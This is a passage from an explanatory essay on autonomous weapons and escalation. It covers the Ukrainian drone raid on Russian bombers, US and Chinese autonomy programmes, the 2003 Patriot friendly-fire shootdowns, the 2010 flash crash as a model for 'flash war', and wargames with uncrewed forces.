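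Eleven of the 12 destroyed aircraft were Tu-95MS or Tu-22M3 bombers. Ukraine attacked them because Russia uses both types to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, but both can also carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on military sites if the damage would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. The raid came nowhere near doing so, because most of Russia's long-range warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, and its second-strike force survived. bne IntelliNews describes the 41 aircraft as a third of Russia's nuclear delivery systems, but the SBU reportedly claimed only that they were about a third of the bombers that carry cruise missiles.

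Russia's response was restrained by the standards of its doctrine. On 6 June it launched about 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukraine and called this an answer to terrorism. But it had launched 472 drones on the night before the raid, so the retaliation is hard to distinguish from the attacks Russia was already making. Peace talks went ahead in Istanbul the day after the raid, and Borsari sees no change in Moscow's position.

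The longer-lasting effect was that Russia moved its bombers. After earlier drone attacks and then the raid, it sent nearly all its working Tu-95MS aircraft to Ukrainka, a base about 6,000 km from Ukraine that the SBU had failed to hit. AviVector, a Ukrainian group that studies satellite images, counted only 24 of Russia's 55 prewar Tu-95MS as operational by October 2026, according to The Insider's *Less than half of Russia’s prewar fleet of Tu-95MS strategic bombers* (2026). The raid accounts for only seven of the 31 missing from service, and most of the rest are idle or retired. AviVector and Oryx, another group that tracks losses, both count nine destroyed in all Ukrainian attacks on air bases.

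Distance protects the bombers from Ukraine, but 22 of the 24 now share one airfield. An opponent able to reach it could destroy almost the whole active fleet at once, and Russia no longer makes the aircraft. This part of Russia's nuclear force belongs in the middle column of the earlier table on crisis stability, among the weapons that a first strike can destroy. The raid showed that cheap drones can make nuclear weapons vulnerable in this way. Although it did not show that autonomy was necessary, drones that need no mobile network would make such a raid easier to repeat.

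### How the United States and China responded

The United States was planning for large numbers of autonomous weapons before it had learned much from Ukraine's FPV drones. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said the aim was to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. By the August 2025 deadline, the programme had delivered hundreds.

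Planned spending has since risen sharply. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and was the first to give them their own section. The 2027 request included about $54.6 billion for a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, though nearly all of that depended on a separate spending bill. In July 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained that adversaries were making millions of cheap drones a year while American units lacked them, and told the armed forces to treat small drones more like ammunition than aircraft. A $1 billion programme to buy several hundred thousand small attack drones followed. The United States also copied the Iranian-designed Shahed, the model for Russia's long-range drones, and sent its version to the Middle East in late 2025.

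China's motives are harder to establish. Its 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, so its interest in military AI predates the full-scale war in Ukraine. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. Its official defence budget rose by about 7% in both 2025 and 2026, to roughly 1.91 trillion yuan, but China does not publish how much goes to autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot estimate its *k* from its spending. American planners have to guess, with the danger of overestimates described above.

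The American programmes were described as a reaction to a rival, which budget figures alone could not show. But citing a rival also helps anyone seeking money from Congress, and the Americans may have copied the Shahed as much out of admiration for its cheap design as out of fear of it.

### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Some scholars think "AI arms race" is the wrong description. Heather Roff, a political scientist, argued in 2019 that AI is a general technology with many uses, not a weapon that countries can stockpile. In 2021, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. He also pointed out that military spending on AI was too small and growing too slowly to meet the usual definition of an arms race, which requires unusually rapid growth driven by rivalry.

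This objection is right about AI in general. A hospital that buys the same chip as an army has not joined an arms race. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that even on the battlefield, "AI" often means simple algorithms trained on narrow data sets rather than the most advanced language models. Russia's $100 computers would have become available without any war, and armies everywhere would have found uses for them.

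But the objection is much weaker for attack drones, which have no civilian use once they carry a warhead and which both armies count in millions. Scharre's point about money is also weaker now. A request for $54.6 billion, four times the previous year's figure for all autonomous systems, is unusually rapid growth even if Congress grants only part of it. "Arms race" therefore seems a fair name for the drone competition between Russia and Ukraine, and increasingly for the one between the United States and China in autonomous weapons. Guterres's phrase "AI arms race" is too broad because it covers both the weapons, which treaties can limit, and the underlying technology, including general-purpose chips, which would be very hard to limit.

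Azhnyuk gave NPR a different reason for calm. He said that people have faced this problem since they invented fire, and that a human ultimately decides how to use any tool. That argument is weaker when applied to a weapon whose selling point is that it needs less human involvement as it nears the target.

### Haste and testing

Scharre's main worry was that competition would lead states to cut corners on safety, whether or not it was a "race". There is some evidence of this. Kryzhanivska cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who argues that Russia uses Ukrainian cities as a test range. He counts 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. He says Russia did this partly to calibrate their optical guidance, then used videos posted by residents to check the damage. Drones are easier to shoot down in daylight, so the choice needs some explanation, but Luzghin is inferring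 the purpose, and an intent to terrorize residents would be a simpler explanation.

In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to 46 people in May 2025, roughly half its previous size. But the official reason was efficiency, and the cut affected the testing of all kinds of weapons. American developers also still run trials that find faults. Reuters reported that in a 2025 test off California, one autonomous boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck.

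War also tests drones in ways that peacetime ranges do not. American-made small drones that had done well at home often failed in Ukraine because nobody had tested them against such heavy jamming. Azhnyuk's teams fly the Lupynis every day and train its software on hours of combat footage, so they can learn within weeks whether a change helps it hit vehicles.

Both sides learn much less from drones that hit the wrong vehicle than from drones that miss. When a drone misses a tank, the unit that launched it complains. If a drone with no video link destroys a farmer's van, the unit may record a hit, and the van may even end up in the footage used to train the next version. Rapid adaptation is therefore slower to fix faults that kill bystanders or start a crisis than faults that lose battles. Slower testing could correct this, but only if somebody looked for such errors, and an army that expects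 its new weapon to stop working in six weeks has little reason to wait.

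## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot, an American air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. It had been in service for 19 years, and its software followed fixed rules, so it was not unpredictable in the way people often imagine AI to be. But neither the engineers who wrote the rules nor the crews who relied on them had worked out what would happen in the conditions of that war.

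### How the Patriot chose its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several missile launchers. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The classification depends partly on how the object flies and partly on whether it answers an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft should reply with the right code, but its equipment can break, so a missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile.

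In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot's computer ranks the threats and the crew must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless somebody stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under human supervision. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement.

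Engineers had adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. When it entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraq's Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage every step. By 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

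### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed both men in the aircraft instantly.

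Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence. It also describes how several faults combined:

- The computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
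- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power that set off no cockpit warning.
- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to rely on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

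If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders tried to add a human check. They left batteries in automatic mode but had them keep their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone switched it to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. In his last email home, he had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003). Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false ballistic missile track on the Patriot system. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher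 fired. As the interceptor neared the false missile's expected position, it turned on its seeker, found White's jet instead, and killed him.

The official summary differs from Hawley's account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the centre had ordered the launch. The two accounts may describe the same order, one by what it was meant to do and the other by what it did. Hawley's version explains more, since the official summary leaves out how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. But Hawley had opposed using automatic mode since the early 1990s, and the accident supported his case.

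### What the investigations found

Central Command blamed the misidentification of the Tornado on the aircraft's IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). By contrast, five of the eight contributory factors that the British board listed concerned the Patriot and how the Army used it. In the F/A-18 case, investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was hindsight, and Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

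The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, identified three broader shortfalls. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries were badly connected to other air defences. The Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The panel recommended giving operators more control. It also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because crews engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage.

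Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. With so few cases, this is a poor estimate of the underlying rate. If the engagements were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

The number of friendly flights matters more. Suppose a classifier never misses a missile and wrongly flags only one friendly flight in 4,500, which makes it right about friendly aircraft more than 99.9% of the time. Over 41,000 flights, it would still raise about nine false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so about half of its alarms would be false. A crew could have very good reason to trust such a system in general and still be wrong to trust any particular alarm.

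### Automation bias

Kahn and colleagues describe two forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's bad advice. Kahn and colleagues classify the Patriot shootdowns as errors of commission. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, mostly through rote drills. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode.

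More training would not solve the problem of staying alert. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

"Bias" may be a little unfair to the crew that shot down the Tornado. They checked the IFF, which seemed to confirm the computer's classification. They had no view of the wider airspace and only a minute to decide. A sceptical crew might have held fire, but they would have been risking their own lives on very little information.

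In the F/A-18 case, Central Command found that the matching reports made everyone more confident. Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources are independent. If two sensors each raise a false alarm independently one time in 100, both will be wrong together one time in 10,000. But two Patriot batteries use the same kind of radar and software, so the same conditions can cause the same error in both, and the second report may then add almost no evidence.

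Scharre sees this as a basic difference between people and machines. People in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, while identical machines can repeat one mistake across a whole front.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have accidents however carefully people run them. He called these "normal accidents", meaning inevitable rather than frequent. They occur in systems that are both complex, so parts interact in ways nobody expected, and "tightly coupled", so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

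Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A second valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and its light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed more than two hours to find the stuck valve.

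Scharre applies this theory to the Patriot, and it fits the combination of small faults behind the Tornado shootdown well. The idea that nobody could have foreseen the accident is less convincing, because the military already knew that IFF was unreliable and Hawley had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

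*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that normal accident theory takes too narrow a view of software-dependent weapons, and looks instead to flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop their code. The Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying missiles are a good example, since they were chosen long before the crew had one minute to decide.

Research on "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control teams, offers a more hopeful answer to Perrow. These groups run dangerous systems with few accidents. They look for small failures, learn from them and let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank. Hawley thinks Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

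Patriot is usually compared with the US Navy's Aegis system, which has similar automatic modes. Kahn and colleagues report that several qualified sailors help identify each track, and that a 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF might be faulty. Notes on Scharre's book *Army of none* compare Aegis operators to programmers because they write and test the rules the system follows.

This approach has also failed, on the *Vincennes* in 1988 and again in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both people in the first jet ejected safely. Sailors on the cruiser had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The IFF was faulty again, and the sailors on watch did not know it. The Navy's investigation held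 the captain responsible for the decision to fire. It also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge the mistake firmly enough, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group.

A defender of high-reliability research could reply that the *Gettysburg* had stopped behaving like a high-reliability organisation, and would probably be right. But if every accident counts as proof that the organisation was not reliable enough, no accident can count against high-reliability theory. Perrow's theory has a similar weakness, since any long safe record can be explained by saying that the accident has not happened yet. In practice, good habits seem to reduce accidents, but they can lapse within weeks.

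### When the classifier learns its own rules

The British investigators could examine the Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A learned classifier, a program trained on many labelled examples to tell targets apart, is much harder to assess this way because it stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, with no single rule for an engineer to tighten. It might still have identified the Tornado correctly, because it can weigh many more features at once.

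Learned classifiers are least reliable in conditions unlike those in their training examples. The Lupynis drone's software was trained on footage of the war in Ukraine, so success there is weak evidence of how it would perform in a desert. Opponents can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose, sometimes with changes that would not fool a person. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that putting tyres on an aircraft's wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise it as a plane.

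It is hard to show through testing that a classifier will rarely mistake friendly aircraft for threats. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one friendly flight in 20,000, testers need about 60,000 friendly flights without an error. That is more than the coalition flew in the main phase of the Iraq war. Simulations can supply that many flights, but only for situations that somebody thought to simulate. Retraining the classifier also makes earlier results less relevant.

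Armed forces publish little about how often learned classifiers fail. The Forge cites journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting that Lavender, Israeli software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, had error rates as high as 10%, and that supervisors missed many of the errors. Lavender is a decision-support system rather than a weapon.

The best recent evidence on testing comes from conventional software. In December 2025, Navy officers said they had found a number of flaws in Aegis code during two years in which more than 30 warships saw combat. The IFF problem on the *Gettysburg* also affected other ships. Aegis had these flaws even though it had been at sea for about four decades and its engineers could read the code.

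People also shoot down friendly aircraft without much help from machines. Three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, and the suspected attacker was a piloted Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* nevertheless draws a warning about AI from the incident.

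### Why the shootdowns did not escalate

Neither Patriot accident led to retaliation, because the attackers and victims were on the same side. Britain had no reason to think that an American crew wanted to kill British airmen, and its investigators could read US witnesses' statements. After the second accident, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, and no Patriot fired again in that campaign.

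Suppose instead that country A's battery shoots down country B's patrol plane during a crisis. A says its software made a mistake, but to prove this, A might have to reveal how the software classifies targets, which would help B evade it in a war. A might not even know what went wrong. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its summary of the F/A-18 inquiry, and the summary did not explain the misidentification. B's leaders might have only hours to decide whether the attack was deliberate. If several of A's batteries made the same error at once, the shootdowns would look very much like a planned attack.

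B might still hold back. Iran did not widen the war after the *Vincennes* shootdown, although Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America.

A country can also blame a rival for its own mistake. On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile threats against ships and American forces. Iranian officials said another American aircraft had hit it. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that US Central Command confirmed this two days after the crash. Neither side has said automation was involved. But if Washington had assumed Iran was responsible and struck back that evening, the confirmation would have come too late to prevent the strike.

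## The 2010 stock market flash crash and the idea of a flash war

In both Patriot accidents, the automated weapons were all on one side, so the accidents do not show that opposing systems could trigger each other. The best-known case of rival automated systems interacting comes from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, without any news to explain it, and recovered almost as quickly. Paul Scharre and others have argued that automated weapons could start or widen a war in a similar way.

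### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length. The two works are not fully independent, because Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC and the report drew on an early version of the study.

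Prices had been falling all day and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the contracts sold.

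High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. These trades added to the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few of the trades were with buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and other middlemen never held more than about 6,000 between them. Other traders would buy the rest only at much lower prices.

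In the few minutes before 2:45:28, the main share indices fell by 5–6%, to lows 9–10% below their opening levels. By then, E-mini buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Trading restarted with an auction, and prices steadied and then rose. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop. The fund's program went on selling until 2:51 without setting off another fall.

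The safeguard covered only the E-mini, and some of the most extreme prices for individual shares came after the pause. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

### Disagreement about the causes

In April 2015, police in London arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader whom US prosecutors accused of "spoofing", or placing orders he did not intend to execute, in order to move the price. A senior CFTC official called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. A judge gave him a year of home detention.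 The plea does not show that he caused the crash, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to it.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, consider it very unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined E-mini orders to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They think a nervous market and the fund's sale are enough to explain the crash. They also looked at 9 August 2011, another nervous day, when the exchange handled more messages than ever before. Prices followed a similar path that afternoon but did not suddenly plunge, so heavy machine traffic in a nervous market does not always produce a crash.

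Aldrich and colleagues are less sure why prices recovered. During the fall, some reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the market later and later. Once the delay hit 90 seconds, these reports were labeled as late, and prices began to recover almost at once. Buyers may have returned because of the five-second pause, because they could again tell which prices were current, or for both reasons. The pause probably helped, but anyone who wants to copy it in war can't be certain that it did.

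The finding most relevant to weapons, from Kirilenko and colleagues, is that the high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern as on the previous three days, even while prices collapsed. The fund's program also did what its rules required. Testing any of these programs alone would probably not have revealed the danger, because it arose from their interaction and from the shortage of buyers.

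### Scharre's argument

Scharre argues that opposing military systems share the features that made the crash possible, including untested interactions and pressure for speed. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that made them faster but badly.

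Markets also have regulators who can halt trading. In June 2010 the SEC approved "circuit breakers", rules that halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, 2010). These halts are routine, and Scharre notes that more than 1,000 occurred on a single day in August 2015. Nobody has the authority to halt a war in this way. Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) warns that a flash war would be far worse than a flash crash.

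Scharre is concerned about judgement as well as speed. A commander can tell a sailor to defend the ship but not to start a war, and trust the sailor to work out what that means. Such an order is much harder to write into a program. But he does not expect machines to fight at this speed along a whole front for several decades.

### How an exchange grows or dies out

Suppose two countries' automated systems respond to every attack with one *r* times as large, and each response takes two seconds. After *n* responses, the latest attack is *r*ⁿ times as large as the first.

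| Exchanges | Time | Size of latest attack, *r* = 1.2 | Size of latest attack, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 seconds | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 20 seconds | 6.2 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 40 seconds | 38 | 0.01 |

A rule to answer each attack with one 20% stronger might seem like ordinary firmness to whoever sets it, but within 40 seconds the attacks would be about 38 times as strong as the first. If each answer were 20% weaker, they would fall to about 1% of the first attack's strength. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the general point that a feedback loop can either amplify or dampen behaviour. Speed determines whether anyone can step in before the damage is done, but not whether the attacks grow or shrink.

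The two sides may also follow different rules. If A answers each attack with one 1.5 times as large, and B with one 0.8 times as large, the attacks grow by a factor of 1.2 with each pair of answers, despite B's restraint. For the attacks to shrink, B would have to answer each one with less than two-thirds of its size. As in Richardson's equations, the outcome depends on the product of the two sides' reactions.

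### Pauses, caps and human checks

A pause by itself only delays the growth. Suppose both sides stop for five minutes after the tenth exchange, when attacks are 6.2 times the size of the first. If they resume with *r* = 1.2, attacks still reach 38 times the size of the first after ten more exchanges, five minutes later than they would have without the pause. If people use the pause to lower *r* to 0.8, ten more exchanges reduce attacks to about two-thirds the size of the first. The stock market's pause presumably helped in a similar way, by giving buyers time to come back.

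If each answer is capped at five times the first attack, the exchange stops growing at the ninth answer and continues at that level. The 20 answers together total about 80 times the first attack, instead of 224 times without the cap. The cap also works if only one side adopts it, because if A never fires more than five units, B never answers with more than six.

A human check requires a person to approve each answer. Defense One (2015) called this a "human circuit breaker". If approval takes ten minutes, 20 exchanges take more than three hours instead of 40 seconds. Approvers can also refuse, and if each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, all 20 will approve only about 12% of the time. But if automation bias cuts that chance to 1%, all 20 will approve about 82% of the time, and the check mainly adds delay.

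In this model, either side can end the exchange by not answering, so no referee is necessary. In practice, the lack of a referee matters because a government that holds its fire may fear that its enemy will take advantage. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes a treaty to build a circuit breaker into every country's military AI. The breaker would trip when an "escalation metric", based on factors such as the number of combatants and fronts, rose too quickly. The paper acknowledges that combat has no central control and that an aggressor could gain by staying below the threshold.

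Counting combatants and fronts can take hours or days, so the breaker would miss a 40-second exchange. An enemy could also trip it with decoys, much as a spoofer uses fake orders. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes something more modest, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on an existing one for incidents at sea.

### How far war resembles a market

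Most weapons are much slower than stock trades. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h takes 20 minutes to cover 300 km, so 20 exchanges at that pace would take almost seven hours. Leaders could telephone each other in that time, but they might not be able to find out what went wrong.

Armies also run out of weapons. Missiles must be manufactured, whereas a buyer and a seller can create a new futures contract whenever they agree on a price. If the first attack in the example used 10 missiles, the twentieth response would need 383, and the two sides together would have fired about 2,250. Finite stocks therefore limit escalation, though the limit may be very high.

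The physical damage from attacks could lower or raise *r*. Destroying launchers leaves the victim fewer weapons for retaliation, but a side that expects to lose its launchers has a reason to use them immediately, which is again the problem of crisis stability. The damage is also permanent. Share prices were close to normal within about half an hour, whereas a flash war could sink a ship and kill its crew before anyone stopped it.

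Critics of the flash war idea rely heavily on the fact that governments choose how much authority to delegate. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to give up consequential decisions. Such reluctance is a good reason to doubt that machines will decide to go to war. But an exchange of fire can begin without that decision if leaders have given ships or batteries standing permission to shoot, which the Patriot batteries had in 2003.

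### Where a flash war is most plausible

Of all military operations, cyber operations most resemble automated stock trading, because they can reach their targets in milliseconds and copying a program costs almost nothing. In a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, its host, Luisa Rodriguez, contrasts physical warfare, which depends on logistics, with cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. But a cyberattack often depends on a particular flaw in the target's software, which the defender may fix after the first use. An automatic reply also requires identifying the attacker, which is difficult because attackers often work through other people's computers. The greater danger may be a side effect. For example, a program that disables a warning radar could look like preparation for a missile attack.

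Missile defence is fast enough for a flash war but usually doesn't create a feedback loop. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile ends one attack without starting another, so *r* is close to zero. This changes if the defence mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile, or if the same network automatically fires at the launch site.

Close-range drone combat could have both the speed and the feedback loop. But a drone flying at 100 km/h covers only about 55 metres in two seconds, so the timing in the example fits drones that are already very close together. In a war like Ukraine's, such a burst would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary fighting. It would matter more if two countries at peace both sent armed autonomous drones to patrol the same strait. Those drones would soon run out of ammunition, and reinforcements would take longer to arrive and probably need orders from a person.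 The most likely result is a flash skirmish, after which the two governments would have to decide how to respond.

### The evidence so far

Nobody has publicly documented a flash war. Scharre describes it as a possibility, and he notes that countries have had automated air defences since at least the 1980s but have not widely used the automated modes in conflicts. Even in Ukraine, human pilots fly most drones remotely, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). The conditions for a flash war have therefore been rare, so the lack of one so far is only weak evidence that one could not happen.

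A 2003 incident between US forces shows how an exchange might begin. The day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar. Nobody died. A person fired the only shot, but an aircraft programmed to attack any radar that locked onto it would have done the same.

In spring 2026, the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) repeats a CNN source's remark that this "almost started a war", and *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats the incident as a real danger that the technology industry neglects. If the account is right, people acted on one machine's mistake, and no rival machine reacted. A circuit breaker between opposing systems would therefore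 not have helped, but a person checking the chatbot's answer might have.

CSIS says researchers had not properly tested claims about flash wars, and in 2023 it ran two crisis games. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, led a country in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly split them into two groups and told only one group how advanced the rival's AI was. It found no statistically significant difference in how the groups first responded to the crisis, and most players combined military measures with diplomacy and other measures.

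This is some evidence that experienced people do not panic at the thought of a rival's AI, but very little evidence about flash wars. With about 15 people in each group, the games could reliably detect only a huge difference, such as 30% of one group choosing an option and 80% of the other. The organisers had also fixed the rival's moves in advance, so the players could not affect them. A better test needs two sides that can respond to each other, as in a RAND wargame with autonomous forces.

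## Wargames and real clashes involving drones and autonomous forces

Wargames, exercises in which people play the leaders or commanders in an imagined conflict, are one of the few ways to study how people respond when machines do the fighting, because real cases are rare and governments keep most of the records secret. Much of the evidence mixes up autonomy with the absence of a crew, though leaders might respond quite differently to the two. A remotely piloted drone has no crew aboard but fires only when a person decides it should, while a Phalanx gun can fire by itself from a crewed ship.

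### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) draws on a wargame in which players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. The players signaled resolve through the autonomy settings they chose for these systems. RAND reports that the speed of the machines led to inadvertent escalation.

One game can show that this kind of escalation is conceivable, but not how often it would happen. Its designers also decide how the imaginary weapons behave, so if the rules make machines return fire at once, rapid escalation follows partly from the rules. The players' own choices are more informative, and it is a little worrying that they used autonomy to show resolve. Rivals cannot easily inspect software, so a government could give up some control of its weapons as a signal without its rivals noticing.

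The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attacker who kills a crew expects retaliation. Yet RAND found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment. Both findings could be true if allies and enemies judge the change differently.

Burgess Laird, who contributed to the study, describes in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) how escalation might happen. He imagines NATO sending swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. Russia's nuclear forces depend on the same networks, so Moscow might think NATO was targeting its nuclear weapons and use them while it could. But crewed bombers attacking the same targets would cause much the same fear. Another of Laird's examples depends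 more on autonomy itself. If one side reduces its attacks to make room for talks, a person might recognise the offer, while a machine programmed to exploit every opportunity might attack harder.

In a later game by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the United States and China faced each other in the South China Sea with large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that people controlled some of these remotely and AI controlled others, and that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the communications link works. Removing the crew can therefore cause confusion even without autonomy. Mixing both kinds of weapon in a game is realistic, but it makes it hard to tell whether removing the crew or adding autonomy caused a problem.

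### Losing a drone and losing a crew

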